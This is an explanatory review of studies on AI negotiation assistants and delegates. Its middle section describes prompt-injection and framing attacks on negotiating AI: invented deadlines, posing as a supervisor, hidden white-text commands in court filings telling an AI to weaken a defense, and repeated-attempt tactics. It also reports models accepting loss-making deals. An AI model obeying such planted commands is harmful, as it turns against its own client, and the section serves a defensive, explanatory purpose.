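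When both sides have AI help, preparation of this kind has an advantage over extraction because two prepared sides are more likely to find a trade that benefits both, such as the one on the van's delivery date. If both delegates extract each other's limits, neither gains an advantage, and a counterpart can prevent extraction entirely by refusing to answer. NegoMate's list would also suit an advisor, since the client can go through the same five steps with a chatbot before writing to the counterpart.

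These results all come from GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model. Many current models reason at length before answering, even when not asked to, and their products usually keep that reasoning out of the messages to the other side. NegoMate's technical advantage would probably be smaller today, although the content of its checklist could still help. The value of warmth might also change, because it depended on when GPT-4o-mini walked away from a cold counterpart, and other models may walk away earlier or later.

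### The person who writes the instructions

In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra tested whether people who delegate to the same model get about the same deal, using the sale of a used Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so the surplus was $4,000. Every participant wrote two sets of instructions, one for an AI buyer and one for an AI seller. According to the AI company Ellmo, 299 people did this and all the agents ran on one model, while another 304 people negotiated over the car with each other by chat.

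The design removed most of the usual reasons for different results. Participants had the same facts, saw examples of good and bad instructions, and could test their agents in simulated negotiations as often as they liked before submitting them. They also had the same goal, because their bonus depended on the average surplus their two agents won. Even someone who disliked haggling earned more by writing instructions that made the agents haggle well.

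Even so, the AI agents' results varied at least as much as those of people who negotiated for themselves. Each person's agents negotiated with many other people's agents, so the researchers could separate the writer's effect from the opponent's, and the results consistently depended on who wrote the instructions. Participants' characteristics, such as gender and personality, explained about 17% of the variation. The AI didn't know these characteristics, so they could affect the outcome only through what people wrote. Some of them had the opposite effect when people negotiated directly.

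The instructions themselves explained far more of the variation. Imas and colleagues converted each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and found that the embeddings accounted for 63% of it. Embeddings can pick up chance patterns because they contain so many numbers, so the exact figure deserves some caution. But it is far above what we would expect if the differences came only from the model's randomness.

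Imas and colleagues use the term *machine fluency* for the ability to instruct an AI so that it pursues what the client wants. This skill is different from bargaining skill. An experienced car dealer might know from a buyer's face when to stop pushing, but fail to express that as a rule a model can follow. Someone who has never bought a car might still write clear instructions about what to offer first, how fast to concede and when to walk away.

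For example, if the van's buyer wrote only "get me a good price", the model would have to decide what a good price is, whether to mention Monday, and whether losing the van would be worse than paying $10,800. He could instead tell it to open at $8,500, concede in small steps, never exceed $11,000, and offer up to $800 more for delivery today. These instructions cover most of what he cares about, but he may still overlook something, such as what to do if the seller offers a set of winter tires instead of a lower price.

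No client can foresee every such case. A human agent whose commission is a share of the savings has a reason to look for them in situations the client never mentioned. A commission doesn't motivate a model this way. In those situations, the model relies on habits from its training, which the client can't inspect. Imas and colleagues call this risk *specification hazard*. It should be smaller with an advisor, because the client can correct a misunderstanding about the tires when it comes up.

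Machine fluency could create a new kind of inequality between clients, or reduce an old one if people who are uncomfortable haggling write good instructions. The experiment shows that fluency differs between people and that their characteristics partly predict it, but not how quickly people can learn it. A client can ask a chatbot to draft the instructions, which might narrow the differences considerably.

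### Why instructions seemed to matter less in Project Deal

The Camry results appear to conflict with those of Anthropic's *Project Deal*, in which Claude agents traded belongings on behalf of 69 company employees. According to Particle News' *Anthropic's Project Deal Proves Agent-to-Agent Commerce Works*, the agents' starting instructions had little effect on whether an item sold or at what price, but stronger models got better results.

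One possible explanation is that a strong model needs less guidance. If it can already prepare, open and concede well, a client's poor instructions do less damage. Project Deal used Claude Opus and the smaller Claude Haiku, and both may have handled vague instructions better than GPT-4o-mini did in the MIT competition.

The evidence for this is mixed. Zhang, Chen and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, tested more than 30 models and found that more capable ones took more from weaker ones, so ability matters in at least some games. But Imas and colleagues found that better models made little difference in their car negotiations, and Shah and colleagues found no improvement with them. None of these results directly shows that instructions lose their effect as models improve. Testing that would require giving the same range of instructions to weak and strong models.

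The instructions in Project Deal also differed less in substance than those in the Camry experiment. Claude interviewed each employee about what to trade, the asking prices and the negotiating style, and Anthropic put the answers into each agent's instructions, so employees didn't need to be good at writing instructions. Since the asking price was already stated, much of the rest concerned tone. One participant, for example, asked for an exasperated style. In the Camry experiment, people had to devise the whole strategy themselves, including when to concede.

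Sample size is another likely reason. The Project Deal agents closed 186 trades for many different items, worth just over $4,000 in total, or about $22 each. If one agent sold a lamp for $25 and another sold a bicycle for $40, it would be hard to tell how much of the difference came from their instructions. In the Camry experiment, every agent negotiated over the same car and met many opponents, so luck largely averaged out. Project Deal could have missed a real effect of a few dollars per trade.

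The standardized interviews and the small, varied sample could together explain the result even if Claude were as sensitive to instructions as an older model. The safest reading is that a friendly or gruff tone matters little once prices are set, and that clients should put more effort into limits, priorities and the conditions for walking away.

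## Framing attacks on the other side's assistant

An AI advisor reads its client's instructions alongside messages and documents from the other side, so the other side can write them to influence the AI instead of the client.

### Persuasion, framing, pressure and injection

A message can influence a negotiating AI in at least four ways.

| Type | How it works | Example from the van sale |
|---|---|---|
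| Honest persuasion | Gives true information or sound reasons | The buyer shows that similar vans sell for $9,000 |
| Misleading framing | Gives a false picture of the situation or the task | The buyer invents a deadline, or a rule against counteroffers |
| Emotional pressure | Makes refusal unpleasant without adding relevant facts | The buyer pleads or hurls insults |
| Prompt injection | Passes off the sender's text as an instruction to obey | The buyer's message imitates a notice from the software that runs the seller's AI |

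A *framing attack* uses misleading framing to make the counterpart's AI misread its task or situation and so act against its client. The AI is still trying to serve its client, but on false premises, whereas after a successful prompt injection it follows the sender's instructions.

Suppose the buyer falsely says that he must choose another van by six o'clock. This is misleading framing whether the seller or her delegate reads it. If the deadline were real, mentioning it would be honest persuasion, even though it would put her under the same pressure.

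The lie may still work better on the delegate than on the seller. She can ask a friend, or notice that the buyer is still texting at seven, but her delegate has little information about the sale beyond the text it receives. Because it can't see the van in her driveway, it may also accept claims that she would dismiss at once, such as that the sale is really a test that rewards quick acceptance.

Framing and injection can be hard to tell apart. The false statement "This site allows only one counteroffer" becomes an injection if the sender formats it as a notice from the site's operator and adds an order to accept, much like the disguised message that Inject+Voss used in the MIT competition. Pleading can also overlap with persuasion, since a buyer who mentions that he has lost his job may be telling the truth. A seller who refuses to lower her price isn't attacking anyone, even if her refusal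 costs the buyer a lot.

### An opponent selected only for profit

Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026), in *Profit is the Red Team*, tested which of these methods an opponent would find if it were optimized only to make money. The opponent was always GPT-5.2 with fixed weights, and an automated search rewrote its instructions. In each of five rounds, the search produced three variants of every set of instructions, had them play against the target, and kept the four that earned the most. Nobody told the opponent to deceive or labeled its messages as attacks.

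In one of the four games, two delegates divide 100 points. A deal deducts 30 points from each side's share, so a share below 30 is a loss, and walking away gives zero. An even split gives each side a gain of 20. The table shows average gains over 20 negotiations with each target. The last column shows the effect of giving the target extra rules as a defense.

| Target | Opponent's gain before the search | Opponent's gain after | Target's gain under attack | Target's gain with extra rules |
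|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 | 65.0 | −25.0 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 | 64.5 | −24.5 | 5.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 | 57.9 | −17.9 | 1.6 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 | 55.3 | −15.3 | 4.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.3 | 42.4 | −2.4 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.3 | 39.1 | −13.1 | 9.3 |

All six targets lost points on average, although each could have scored zero by refusing to make a deal. GPT-OSS-120B accepted 5 points out of 100. Every deal creates a total gain of 40, so the averages imply that GPT-5.2 made a deal in 13 of the 20 negotiations and lost about 20 points each time. That is a worse result than the opponent's average gain of 39.1 suggests.

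The other games gave similar results:

- In a trade worth 40 points in total, the opponent gained more than 40 on average against five of the six targets, which therefore traded at a loss.
- In a sealed-bid auction for an item worth 30 to each bidder, the opponent beat GPT-OSS-120B while paying less than 1 on average.
- In a game about funding a shared project, which cost 100 and was worth 70 to each player, GPT-OSS-120B paid the entire cost every time.

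Wang and colleagues report that the opponent relied mainly on negotiation-style tactics, such as urgency and invented procedures or constraints, and less on jailbreaks, which are messages meant to make a model break its rules. In the game about dividing points, the opponent convinced a target that the scoring worked in reverse, so that a smaller share was worth more. In the auction, it posed as a supervisor and announced that only very low bids were valid. In the funding game, it warned that the system might record only the first contribution.

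The study's own examples suggest that injection played a larger part than this summary implies. The study sorted the opponent's messages into 21 groups, four of which have "injection" or "hijack" in their names. The examples for three others also tell the target to ignore its instructions. Some of the remaining groups are ordinary bargaining, such as proposing an even split. The study doesn't report how much of the profit came from each group, so it is hard to say whether framing alone would have done as much damage.

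False rules may also be unusually convincing in an artificial game, where the target knows the rules only from a short description. Lawsuits and public tenders have many more rules to lie about than a van sale does, including deadlines, required formats and conditions for a valid bid, and the client may not know them either.

GPT-5.2 lost to an opponent running on the same model, so sharing a model did not protect it. Sharing a model may even help an attacker, because the search relied on repeated practice against the target. A negotiator who uses the same product as his counterpart can practice against it in private, though without knowing the counterpart's instructions.

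To defend the targets, Wang and colleagues gave each one the transcripts of its worst losses and had it write a short list of rules for avoiding them. With these rules in its instructions, every target had a positive average gain against the same opponent. But the best result was 9.3, less than half of what an even split would give, so the targets were still not good negotiators.

The opponent in this test also couldn't adapt to the new rules. Wang and colleagues mention preliminary evidence that the targets held up in most settings when the search started again, but that a minority of cases needed more rounds of defense.

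### Begging, insults and stubbornness

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested emotional pressure on AI buyers. They took a mid-sized model, Qwen3-30B, and trained it to buy Amazon products from an AI seller. The reward was the share of the surplus that the buyer captured:

R = (B − P) / (B − C),

where B is the buyer's budget, P is the final price and C is the seller's cost. If the van's buyer paid $9,500, he would score 0.5. An impasse scored 0, and offering more than the budget scored −1.

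The researchers then compared the trained buyer with general models in four negotiations for each of 128 products it hadn't seen. The seller either had no particular personality or had instructions to beg desperately, insult and threaten the buyer, or refuse almost every offer.

| Buyer | Ordinary seller | Begging | Insulting | Unyielding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen3-30B | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
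| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.07 | −0.07 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.07 | −0.02 |
| Untrained Qwen3-30B | 0.01 | −0.02 | −0.16 | −0.37 |

GPT-5.4 scored only 0.02 lower as a buyer against a begging seller than against an ordinary one. Liu and colleagues attribute the general models' weak results against the begging seller to "artificial empathy", but GPT-5.4's results were already weak against the ordinary seller. Insults cut its score by about two-thirds.

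The unyielding seller did the most damage, though its instructions didn't call for deception or abuse. It was much like the hard delegate in the van game. The general models gained almost nothing against it, and even the trained buyer kept only 12% of the surplus. A client worried about manipulation may therefore lose more to stubbornness than to manipulation.

The trained buyer's advantage partly reflects practice, because the hostile sellers ran on the same model as the seller it had trained against. But it also scored 0.41 against an ordinary seller running on GPT-5.4, which it had not trained against, while GPT-5.4 as the buyer scored 0.18. The trained buyer's toughness lost it some deals. It reached agreement with the begging seller 77% of the time, compared with 89% for GPT-5.4.

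### How often injected instructions work

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest recent test of prompt injection, a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. They planted text in emails, web pages, code and other material that the AI read while working for a user. The scenarios weren't negotiations. In one, the attack had to make an assistant mark an email about an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

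Overall, 8,648 attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the AI's final reply also gave the user no sign of it.

Dziemian and colleagues call these rates an upper bound for attacks with a single message, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. A real counterpart usually knows less but can send many messages and adjust them to the replies, which the competition didn't allow.

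A low success rate per attempt also gives limited protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent chance s of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. At 0.5% per attempt, a hundred attempts have a 39% chance of at least one success. Before filing a brief, a litigant can test a hundred versions on his own copy of the model and choose one that worked. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models those attacks had fooled, at least half worked again.

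An attack developed against one model can also work on another. Attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, but attacks that succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus. A client with a robust model is therefore safer from attacks developed on a weaker one.

All of these models date from 2025, and newer ones resist attacks better. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks in OpenAI's own tests. It failed more often when the attack arrived through tools or outside content, a category that includes an opponent's contract or brief. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, also says training has made attacks much harder. But he warns that even 6,000 failed attempts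 against one assistant provide "no guarantees" against a more skilled attacker, and he advises against relying on an AI where an injection could do irreversible damage.

### When the client pastes in the document

An advisor can't accept a bad deal on its own, but it is still exposed to these attacks. Clients routinely paste in the opponent's letter, contract or bid to ask what it means or how to answer it, and in doing so they give the advisor any instructions to the AI that the document contains.

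A person may miss an instruction hidden in a PDF even after reading every page. Sagin explains in *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, an article for the bar association of the Brazilian state of Mato Grosso, that most AI tools extract the characters stored in the file, so white letters on a white background come out like any others. Tiny type and text placed outside the visible page can get through too.

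Sagin describes a case from May 2026 in which a labor court in Parauapebas, in northern Brazil, found white text in a worker's claim for about 842,500 reais. The text instructed any AI reading the document to contest the claim only superficially and leave the supporting documents unchallenged, whatever its user asked for. Contesting a claim is the defendant's job, so the obvious target was an AI helping the employer's lawyer.

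If the text had misled the employer's AI, the lawyer would have received a polite, well-organized but weak defense. He could have checked every sentence and found nothing false, because the problem would have been the arguments it left out. But the employer never filed a defense, so the text had no chance to mislead the AI.

Other hidden commands targeted the court. The Tribunal Regional do Trabalho da 5ª Região, a Brazilian labor appeals court, found white text at the end of a worker's appeal calling for all his requests to be granted. In the United States, a man suing the New York Bariatric Group hid commands in white three-point type telling any AI to side with him, according to SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (2026). LawFuel's *Is This Hidden AI Prompt a New Problem for Lawyers?* (2026) notes that he represented himself in a Connecticut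 court. Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026) reports that he responded to being caught by hiding more commands.

These examples all come from court filings, which judges examine and discuss in public. The same method would work in a supplier's bid or a draft contract, where a victim might never look for it and would have less reason to publicize it. *Prompt Injection em Documentos Judiciais* (2026), by the Brazilian law firm Melo & Alcântara, points out that whoever writes a document controls everything in the file, while opposing counsel normally has neither the tools nor a duty to inspect more than the visible page.

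### Which attacks break the rules

Courts have readily condemned hidden commands. The judge in Parauapebas fined the worker's lawyers 10% of the value of the claim, about 84,250 reais. He held that the attempt alone was enough, regardless of whether anyone had used AI to read the document or whether the command had worked. Brazilian law normally leaves disciplining lawyers to the bar, but the judge ruled that this protection doesn't cover sabotage of the judicial system. The American judge called the hidden text "serious litigation abuse" and took away the plaintiff's right to file electronically.

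Two Brazilian state bars have since provisionally suspended a total of three lawyers while investigating suspected hidden commands, according to Rondônia Dinâmica (2026) and PB Agora's *Advogados da PB são suspensos por suspeita de tentarem manipular IA* (2026). In October, Supreme Court justice Alexandre de Moraes fined a lawyer over a hidden command in a criminal defendant's petition, according to Freitas and Ramalho's *Moraes multa advogado por usar comando oculto de IA em petição* (2026).

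Most of these penalties are based on a duty to the court. Sagin argues that the duty of good faith in litigation also covers the opposing party's AI, which would make the Parauapebas text improper even if no judge had ever used AI. Melo & Alcântara distinguish deliberate injection from hidden text that ends up in a file by accident, so finding white text doesn't by itself prove an attack.

Ordinary honesty rules probably cover many framing attacks by American lawyers. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid a lawyer to knowingly make a false statement of material fact to another person. The official commentary allows some bluffing because it doesn't usually treat estimates of value or claims about what a client would accept as statements of material fact. So a lawyer may say that $50,000 is too low when her client would take it, but she may not invent a court deadline.

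It is less clear whether a statement that only an AI reads counts as a statement to a person. A separate rule forbids conduct involving dishonesty, fraud, deceit or misrepresentation. That rule doesn't require a human recipient, so it probably covers hidden commands.

The van's buyer isn't a lawyer, but he isn't free to lie either. Contract law generally lets a party cancel a deal that the other side obtained by fraud, usually even when the person deceived was the party's human agent. The same reasoning seems to apply to an AI delegate. Sending a gullible AI to negotiate probably shouldn't count as accepting the risk of fraud. The law doesn't usually excuse a fraudster because he picked a gullible employee, and in both cases the loss falls on someone who never heard the lie.

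Emotional pressure is mostly legal unless it turns into threats, and so is refusing to make concessions. The law therefore provides no remedy for the tactic that hurt Liu's buyers most.

### Defenses and their costs

**Price limits outside the model.** Ordinary software can check every offer and block any that breaks the client's limit, even if the AI has been misled. Liu and colleagues did this for their sellers, which couldn't complete a sale below cost. The buyers had no such check, and the untrained Qwen buyer exceeded its budget in 10% of negotiations with an ordinary seller and in 32% when the seller ran on GPT-5.4. In Wang's game about dividing points, a fixed minimum share of 30 would have prevented every loss.

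But a limit prevents only deals that are worse than no deal. In one of Liu's examples, the untrained buyer had a budget of $56 for a bottle of cologne. It first offered $50, then $56 on its second turn, which gave away the whole surplus without exceeding its limit. The trained buyer opened at $10 and paid $30.

A fixed limit can also block good deals. With a limit of $11,000, the van's buyer couldn't pay $11,300 for delivery today, even though that deal would leave him $500 better off. He could set a separate limit for each delivery date, but he would have to think of every such combination of terms in advance.

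**Withholding the reservation price.** No attack can extract a number that the AI doesn't have. The buyer could authorize his delegate to spend up to $9,800 and require it to ask him before going higher. This would cause delays, and he might lose the van if the seller wants $10,200 and the buyer doesn't answer in time. The secrecy is also incomplete, since the delegates that Alavi and Nozari studied revealed their clients' budgets through the way they shopped. Withholding the figure from an advisor makes less sense, because an advisor doesn't write to the seller and can't judge an offer of $10,200 without knowing about the other van.

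**Treating the opponent's text as evidence only.** Sagin recommends telling the AI, before giving it a document, to analyze the contents and ignore any commands in them. This takes little effort, but the model receives both this instruction and the attacker's commands as text, and may still follow the attacker's. Dziemian and colleagues call for stronger designs that keep outside text away from the part of the system that decides what to do. For example, one AI could read a supplier's bid and enter the price, date and conditions in a form, and a second AI could prepare the reply from the form alone.

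The form would also filter out useful information. If the van's buyer mentions that he starts a job on Monday and the form has no field for it, the seller's AI will miss the chance to trade early delivery for a higher price. Separation also doesn't stop misleading framing, because the other side can still enter a false deadline in the date field. Someone has to check the deadline against another source, such as the court's published rules.

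Hidden text is easy to expose. Sagin suggests selecting everything in the PDF and pasting it into a plain text editor, where white letters turn black. Software that reads the page as an image won't pick up invisible text, though it may misread some visible words. Neither method helps against an attack written in visible text.

In guidance for courts in the state of Minas Gerais, CIJMG (2026) calls the judge's own caution and continuous human control the most effective barrier against hidden commands. Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ), in *Nota Técnica n. 2635739* (2026), asks courts to adopt measures to prevent, detect, audit and respond to such attacks.

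A lawyer who reviews only the AI's draft may approve the weak defense that the Parauapebas text called for. She is more likely to notice the gaps if she first reads the claim herself and lists the points that need an answer, but then AI saves her less time.

For small contracts like Walmart's, having a person study every transcript would defeat the purpose of using a chatbot. A buyer could let software enforce the limits on routine deals and have a person review only unusual ones, such as those where the price moved sharply after a supplier cited a new rule or deadline.

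## Whether agreements improve when both sides have AI help

Even when nobody attacks the other side's AI, good help on both sides could leave both clients no better off. If the van's seller learns to hold out for another $300 and the buyer learns to resist, the price may not move. Both gain only if the surplus they obtain together grows, either because they avoid an impasse or because they find better terms, such as immediate delivery.

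AI help can improve either the rate of agreement or the value of each deal while worsening the other. Suppose that 80% of pairs like this buyer and seller reach a deal without AI, always with late delivery and a surplus of $3,000. The average surplus across all pairs, including those with no deal, is $2,400. With AI help, they discover the better delivery date, which raises the surplus per deal to $3,500, but they also bargain harder and only 65% reach a deal. The average falls to $2,275. Delay can also reduce the gain, since the buyer may have to rent a van in the meantime. A high rate of agreement alone is weak evidence that AI helps, because an AI that accepted every offer would never reach an impasse.

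### A trading game in which everyone has help

Zhu and colleagues gave every player in a game the same kind of AI help. The 243 participants played in 81 groups of three, and each group played one game with an advisor, one with a coach and one with a delegate, in random order. On each turn, players chose whether to use the AI, and the other players in their group couldn't see what they chose. All three kinds of help ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast Google model.

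Each of the three players started with ten chips in each of four colors. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone. Each player had a private value for each of the other colors, drawn at random between 10 cents and $1. On each turn, one player offered chips of one color for chips of another, and the other two privately accepted or declined. If both accepted, one of them was picked at random to make the trade. The game ended after nine turns, three per player, and players earned the increase in the value of their chips.

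Suppose one player values blue chips at 20 cents and another values them at 90 cents. If the first gives the second five blue chips for five green ones, the first gains $1.50 and the second gains $2. But neither knows how much the other values the chips, so they have to find such trades by making offers.

The game and the results without AI come from *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). A group's score is the surplus it obtains as a share of the largest surplus it could reach if everyone knew all the values and nobody ended up worse off. A perfect score is unrealistic because values are private, and even a program written specially for the game averaged 0.73 with four colors. People without AI averaged 0.537. They tended to offer one chip for one chip, which looks fair but ignores how differently players value the colors.

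| Help available | Average group score | Difference from no AI | p-value | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (earlier study) | 0.537 | – | – | – |
| Advisor | 0.543 | +0.006 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Coach | 0.563 | +0.026 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Delegate | 0.621 | +0.084 | 0.033 | 0.10 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the help had no effect. Testing three kinds of help makes it more likely that at least one p-value will fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance. Zhu and colleagues corrected for this, in effect multiplying the delegate's p-value of 0.033 by three, which raises it to 0.099. The evidence that the delegate helped is therefore only suggestive, and there is no sign that the advisor or the coach did.

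Players nevertheless preferred the advisor. When asked which kind of help they would choose if they played again, 44% chose the advisor, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach, while 21% wanted none. Many who chose the advisor liked keeping control. But the researchers had deliberately not told them how well the AI played, so they weren't knowingly giving up money.

The comparison with people who had no AI is weaker than the comparison among the three kinds of help, because Zhu and colleagues randomized the order of the three games but took the groups without AI from the earlier study. The conditions also differed slightly. Zhu and colleagues report that both studies paid a $10 base plus a bonus, but Qian and colleagues report a $4 base. Zhu and colleagues also count 72 groups in the baseline, but only 24 groups, or 72 people, played with four colors in the earlier study. If 24 is correct, the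 uncertainty may be larger than the table shows.

Comparing the delegate with the advisor avoids these problems because the same people used both. The gap between them is 0.078, but the difference between advisor and delegate games wasn't significant (p = 0.28) in an analysis of individual gains that also accounted for how often players used the AI.

### The human filter

Zhu and colleagues attribute the delegate's apparent advantage to a *human filter*. In their account, the AI proposes better trades than people do, but people with an advisor or a coach change, override or ignore its proposals before the other players see them, while a delegate's proposals reach them unchanged.

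People did override the AI. Those with an advisor asked it for a proposal on 55% of their turns and sent about 71% of those proposals unchanged, and their edits more often made the trade smaller than larger. Only 30.5% of those who consulted the coach changed their offer afterward, and they kept their first decision to accept or decline a trade 96% of the time, even when the coach recommended the opposite.

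It is less clear that this filtering hurt the players. They also bypassed the delegate, using it for only 48.5% of their proposals. Unedited AI proposals therefore made up about 49% of all proposals in delegate games and about 39% in advisor games (0.55 × 0.71), a difference of less than one proposal per game. The edits were also small, removing an average of 0.58 chips from trades of about a dozen chips.

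The main evidence that the AI's proposals were better is that they created more surplus than the players' own, but this comparison includes only accepted proposals. The acceptance rates below are calculated from how often players used the AI and how many trades of each kind went through.

| Help available | Surplus per accepted trade, with AI | Without AI | Share accepted, with AI | Without AI | Surplus per proposal, with AI | Without AI |
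|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | $3.20 | $2.68 | 39% | 48% | $1.26 | $1.28 |
| Coach | $2.90 | $2.75 | 50% | 48% | $1.44 | $1.33 |
| Delegate | $3.29 | $3.11 | 45% | 50% | $1.49 | $1.54 |

In advisor games, the AI's proposals were more ambitious but were accepted less often, so an average proposal created about the same surplus with or without the AI. In their own analysis, Zhu and colleagues also found no significant link between how often players used the AI and how much they gained. If the AI's proposals weren't better overall, players lost little by ignoring some of them.

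The trades that players proposed *without* AI also differed between games, creating $3.11 each in delegate games and $2.68 in advisor games. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the delegates' good offers improved trading for the whole group. But advisor games had almost as many accepted AI trades (158, against 160) and showed no such effect. Selection could also explain the difference, as Zhu and colleagues partly acknowledge. Good bargainers may have been especially reluctant to hand a turn to a delegate, and the trades made without AI in those games would then have come from better players.

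The human filter explanation also implies that groups should do best with no people involved. In simulations where the AI made every move, groups averaged 0.595, slightly below the 0.621 in delegate games, where people made about half of the proposals. The difference may be due to chance, but it does not support the explanation.

The time limit could also have made the advisor less useful. Players had 60 seconds to make a proposal, and the AI took more than 10 seconds to respond. Those with an advisor had to read the recommendation, judge it and decide in the time left, whereas a delegate acted for them. Players still used the advisor more often than the delegate, but the wait may have kept them from using its advice well. The van's seller has more time, since she can think about her advisor's recommendation overnight.

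Filtering may also have benefits that can't appear in a nine-turn game between strangers. Zhu and colleagues note that the even swaps people favor can build trust and encourage others to reciprocate. A supplier who expects to deal with the same buyer for years might rightly reject a trade that earns more today but seems greedy.

### Preparing with AI before the talks

A different experiment gave people far more time with their advisors and reported far larger gains. In *When AI Joins the Table*, Rana and colleagues (2024) studied negotiations among 120 senior executives. Those with AI took a 2.5-hour course on using language models in negotiation. They then had an hour to prepare, and used the AI to work out the other side's interests, rehearse the negotiation and plan answers to objections. The talks lasted 35 minutes, with one three-minute break when they could consult the AI. People did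 all the talking.

When only the buyer had AI, buyers did 48.2% better than sellers, and when only the seller had it, sellers did 40.6% better than buyers. These figures compare one side with the other, so they don't show whether joint gains grew. When both sides had AI, joint gains were 84.4% higher than when neither did, and the two sides' gains differed by only 2.2%.

An increase of 84.4% is possible only if the pairs without AI did quite badly. If joint gains mean the surplus, those pairs obtained at most 54% of the maximum, because a larger share would put the assisted pairs above 100%. If they obtained 54%, AI help raised the share to nearly 100%. If they obtained 45%, it raised the share to 83%. Either would be a remarkable result for an hour of preparation.

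The sample was also small. The 120 executives formed 60 pairs across four conditions: no AI, AI for the buyer, AI for the seller, and AI for both. If the pairs were split equally, each condition had 15, so a few unusually good or bad deals could change the averages considerably.

The training could also account for some of the gain. Thinking through the other side's interests and rehearsing objections is standard preparation, and people can do it without AI. To isolate the AI's contribution, the researchers would have had to give the unassisted executives equivalent training and the same hour to prepare, and assign the AI at random. Rana and colleagues don't make clear in their summary of the study whether the preparation was equal or the assignment random.

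One proposed explanation is that equal access to AI takes the place of trust. Negotiators usually build trust before revealing what they want, but assisted pairs relied less on doing so and shared 28.7% more information. Among the assisted pairs, however, those that shared more had lower joint gains. Sharing therefore can't easily explain why assisted pairs did so well, although struggling pairs may have talked more in search of a solution.

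Rana also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. In *Why AI Gives Negotiators 48% Better Outcomes (Even Without Trust)*, an AI meets Negotiation Expertise podcast episode about the study, he presents the research alongside the AI workflows he has developed for sales and procurement teams. The experiment is a good reason to test advisors that help people prepare, but the 84.4% figure is not a reliable forecast of their results.

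### Paired delegates against a rational benchmark

AI delegates can be tested on a much larger scale, mainly to see how close they come to what ideally rational negotiators would do. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between AI delegates over a supply contract. The main experiment accounted for 2,160 of these, and in it each of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiated with a copy of itself.

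A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for $60. They have to agree on a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knows whether to expect demand of about 80 units or about 40. Each unsold unit or missed sale loses $30, so the best order equals the expected demand.

The quantity determines the surplus and the payment divides it, much as the delivery date and the price do for the van. If demand follows a bell curve with the spread used in the experiment, a buyer who expects to sell 80 units and orders 80 creates an expected surplus of about $2,160. A payment of $3,500 would give the seller $1,100 of that and the buyer $1,060. Ordering only 60 units would reduce the surplus to about $1,795, whatever the payment.

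A buyer with high demand has a reason to pretend its demand is low so that it can pay less. The benchmark is a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, in which each side makes its best move given its beliefs and rationally updates those beliefs after every offer. In this equilibrium, the two sides reach a deal in the first round if the buyer opens and by the second if the seller does, for an average of 1.25 rounds.

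| Model tier | Deals reached | Average rounds | Share of maximum surplus | Loss-making deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 100.0% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 0.0% |
| Middle | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 0.6% |
| Baseline | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 19.2% |
| All models | 98.9% | 2.98 | 95.4% | 6.5% |

The flagship models, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, obtained nearly all the surplus. In the baseline tier of older models, one side sometimes accepted a contract that it should have expected to lose money on, although every delegate had instructions to reject such contracts. In most of these deals, a buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn from reselling the goods. The loss-making deals came mostly from GPT-4o-mini (36% of its negotiations) and Qwen2.5-14B (20%), the only two models in the experiment that don't reason at length before answering.

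These bad contracts reduced the total surplus only slightly. The models fell 4.6 percentage points short of the maximum, with 0.6 points due to loss-making deals, 1.1 to impasses, and 2.9 to suboptimal quantities. An excessive payment moves money from one client to the other without reducing the total, so a buyer could lose money in a negotiation that scored close to 100% on surplus. Liang and Xu therefore recommend that software check each side's profit before a weaker model can accept a deal.

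The models were also slow by the benchmark's standard, partly because of how the sellers opened. Buyers that made the first offer usually proposed an order close to their real demand, but sellers that did so proposed about 60 units on average, halfway between the two possibilities and right for neither. The two sides then needed further offers to find the right quantity. The flagship models took the most rounds but also reached the best terms.

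To penalize delay, Liang and Xu told the delegates that a deal lost part of its value with every round. With a patience factor of 0.9, for example, a deal in round three is worth 0.9², or 81%, of what it would be worth in round one. Across factors from 0.4 to 0.9, the models kept 66% of the maximum surplus, against 96% for the benchmark. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, the slowest model, fell from 98.7% before the deduction for delay to 50.8% after it.

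That loss is largely artificial, because two delegates can exchange an offer in seconds. Liang and Xu describe the deduction as a stress test and say the actual loss depends on factors such as human review. With advisors, a person has to read, decide and reply in each round, so two additional rounds could take days, and the van's buyer might not have a van by Monday.

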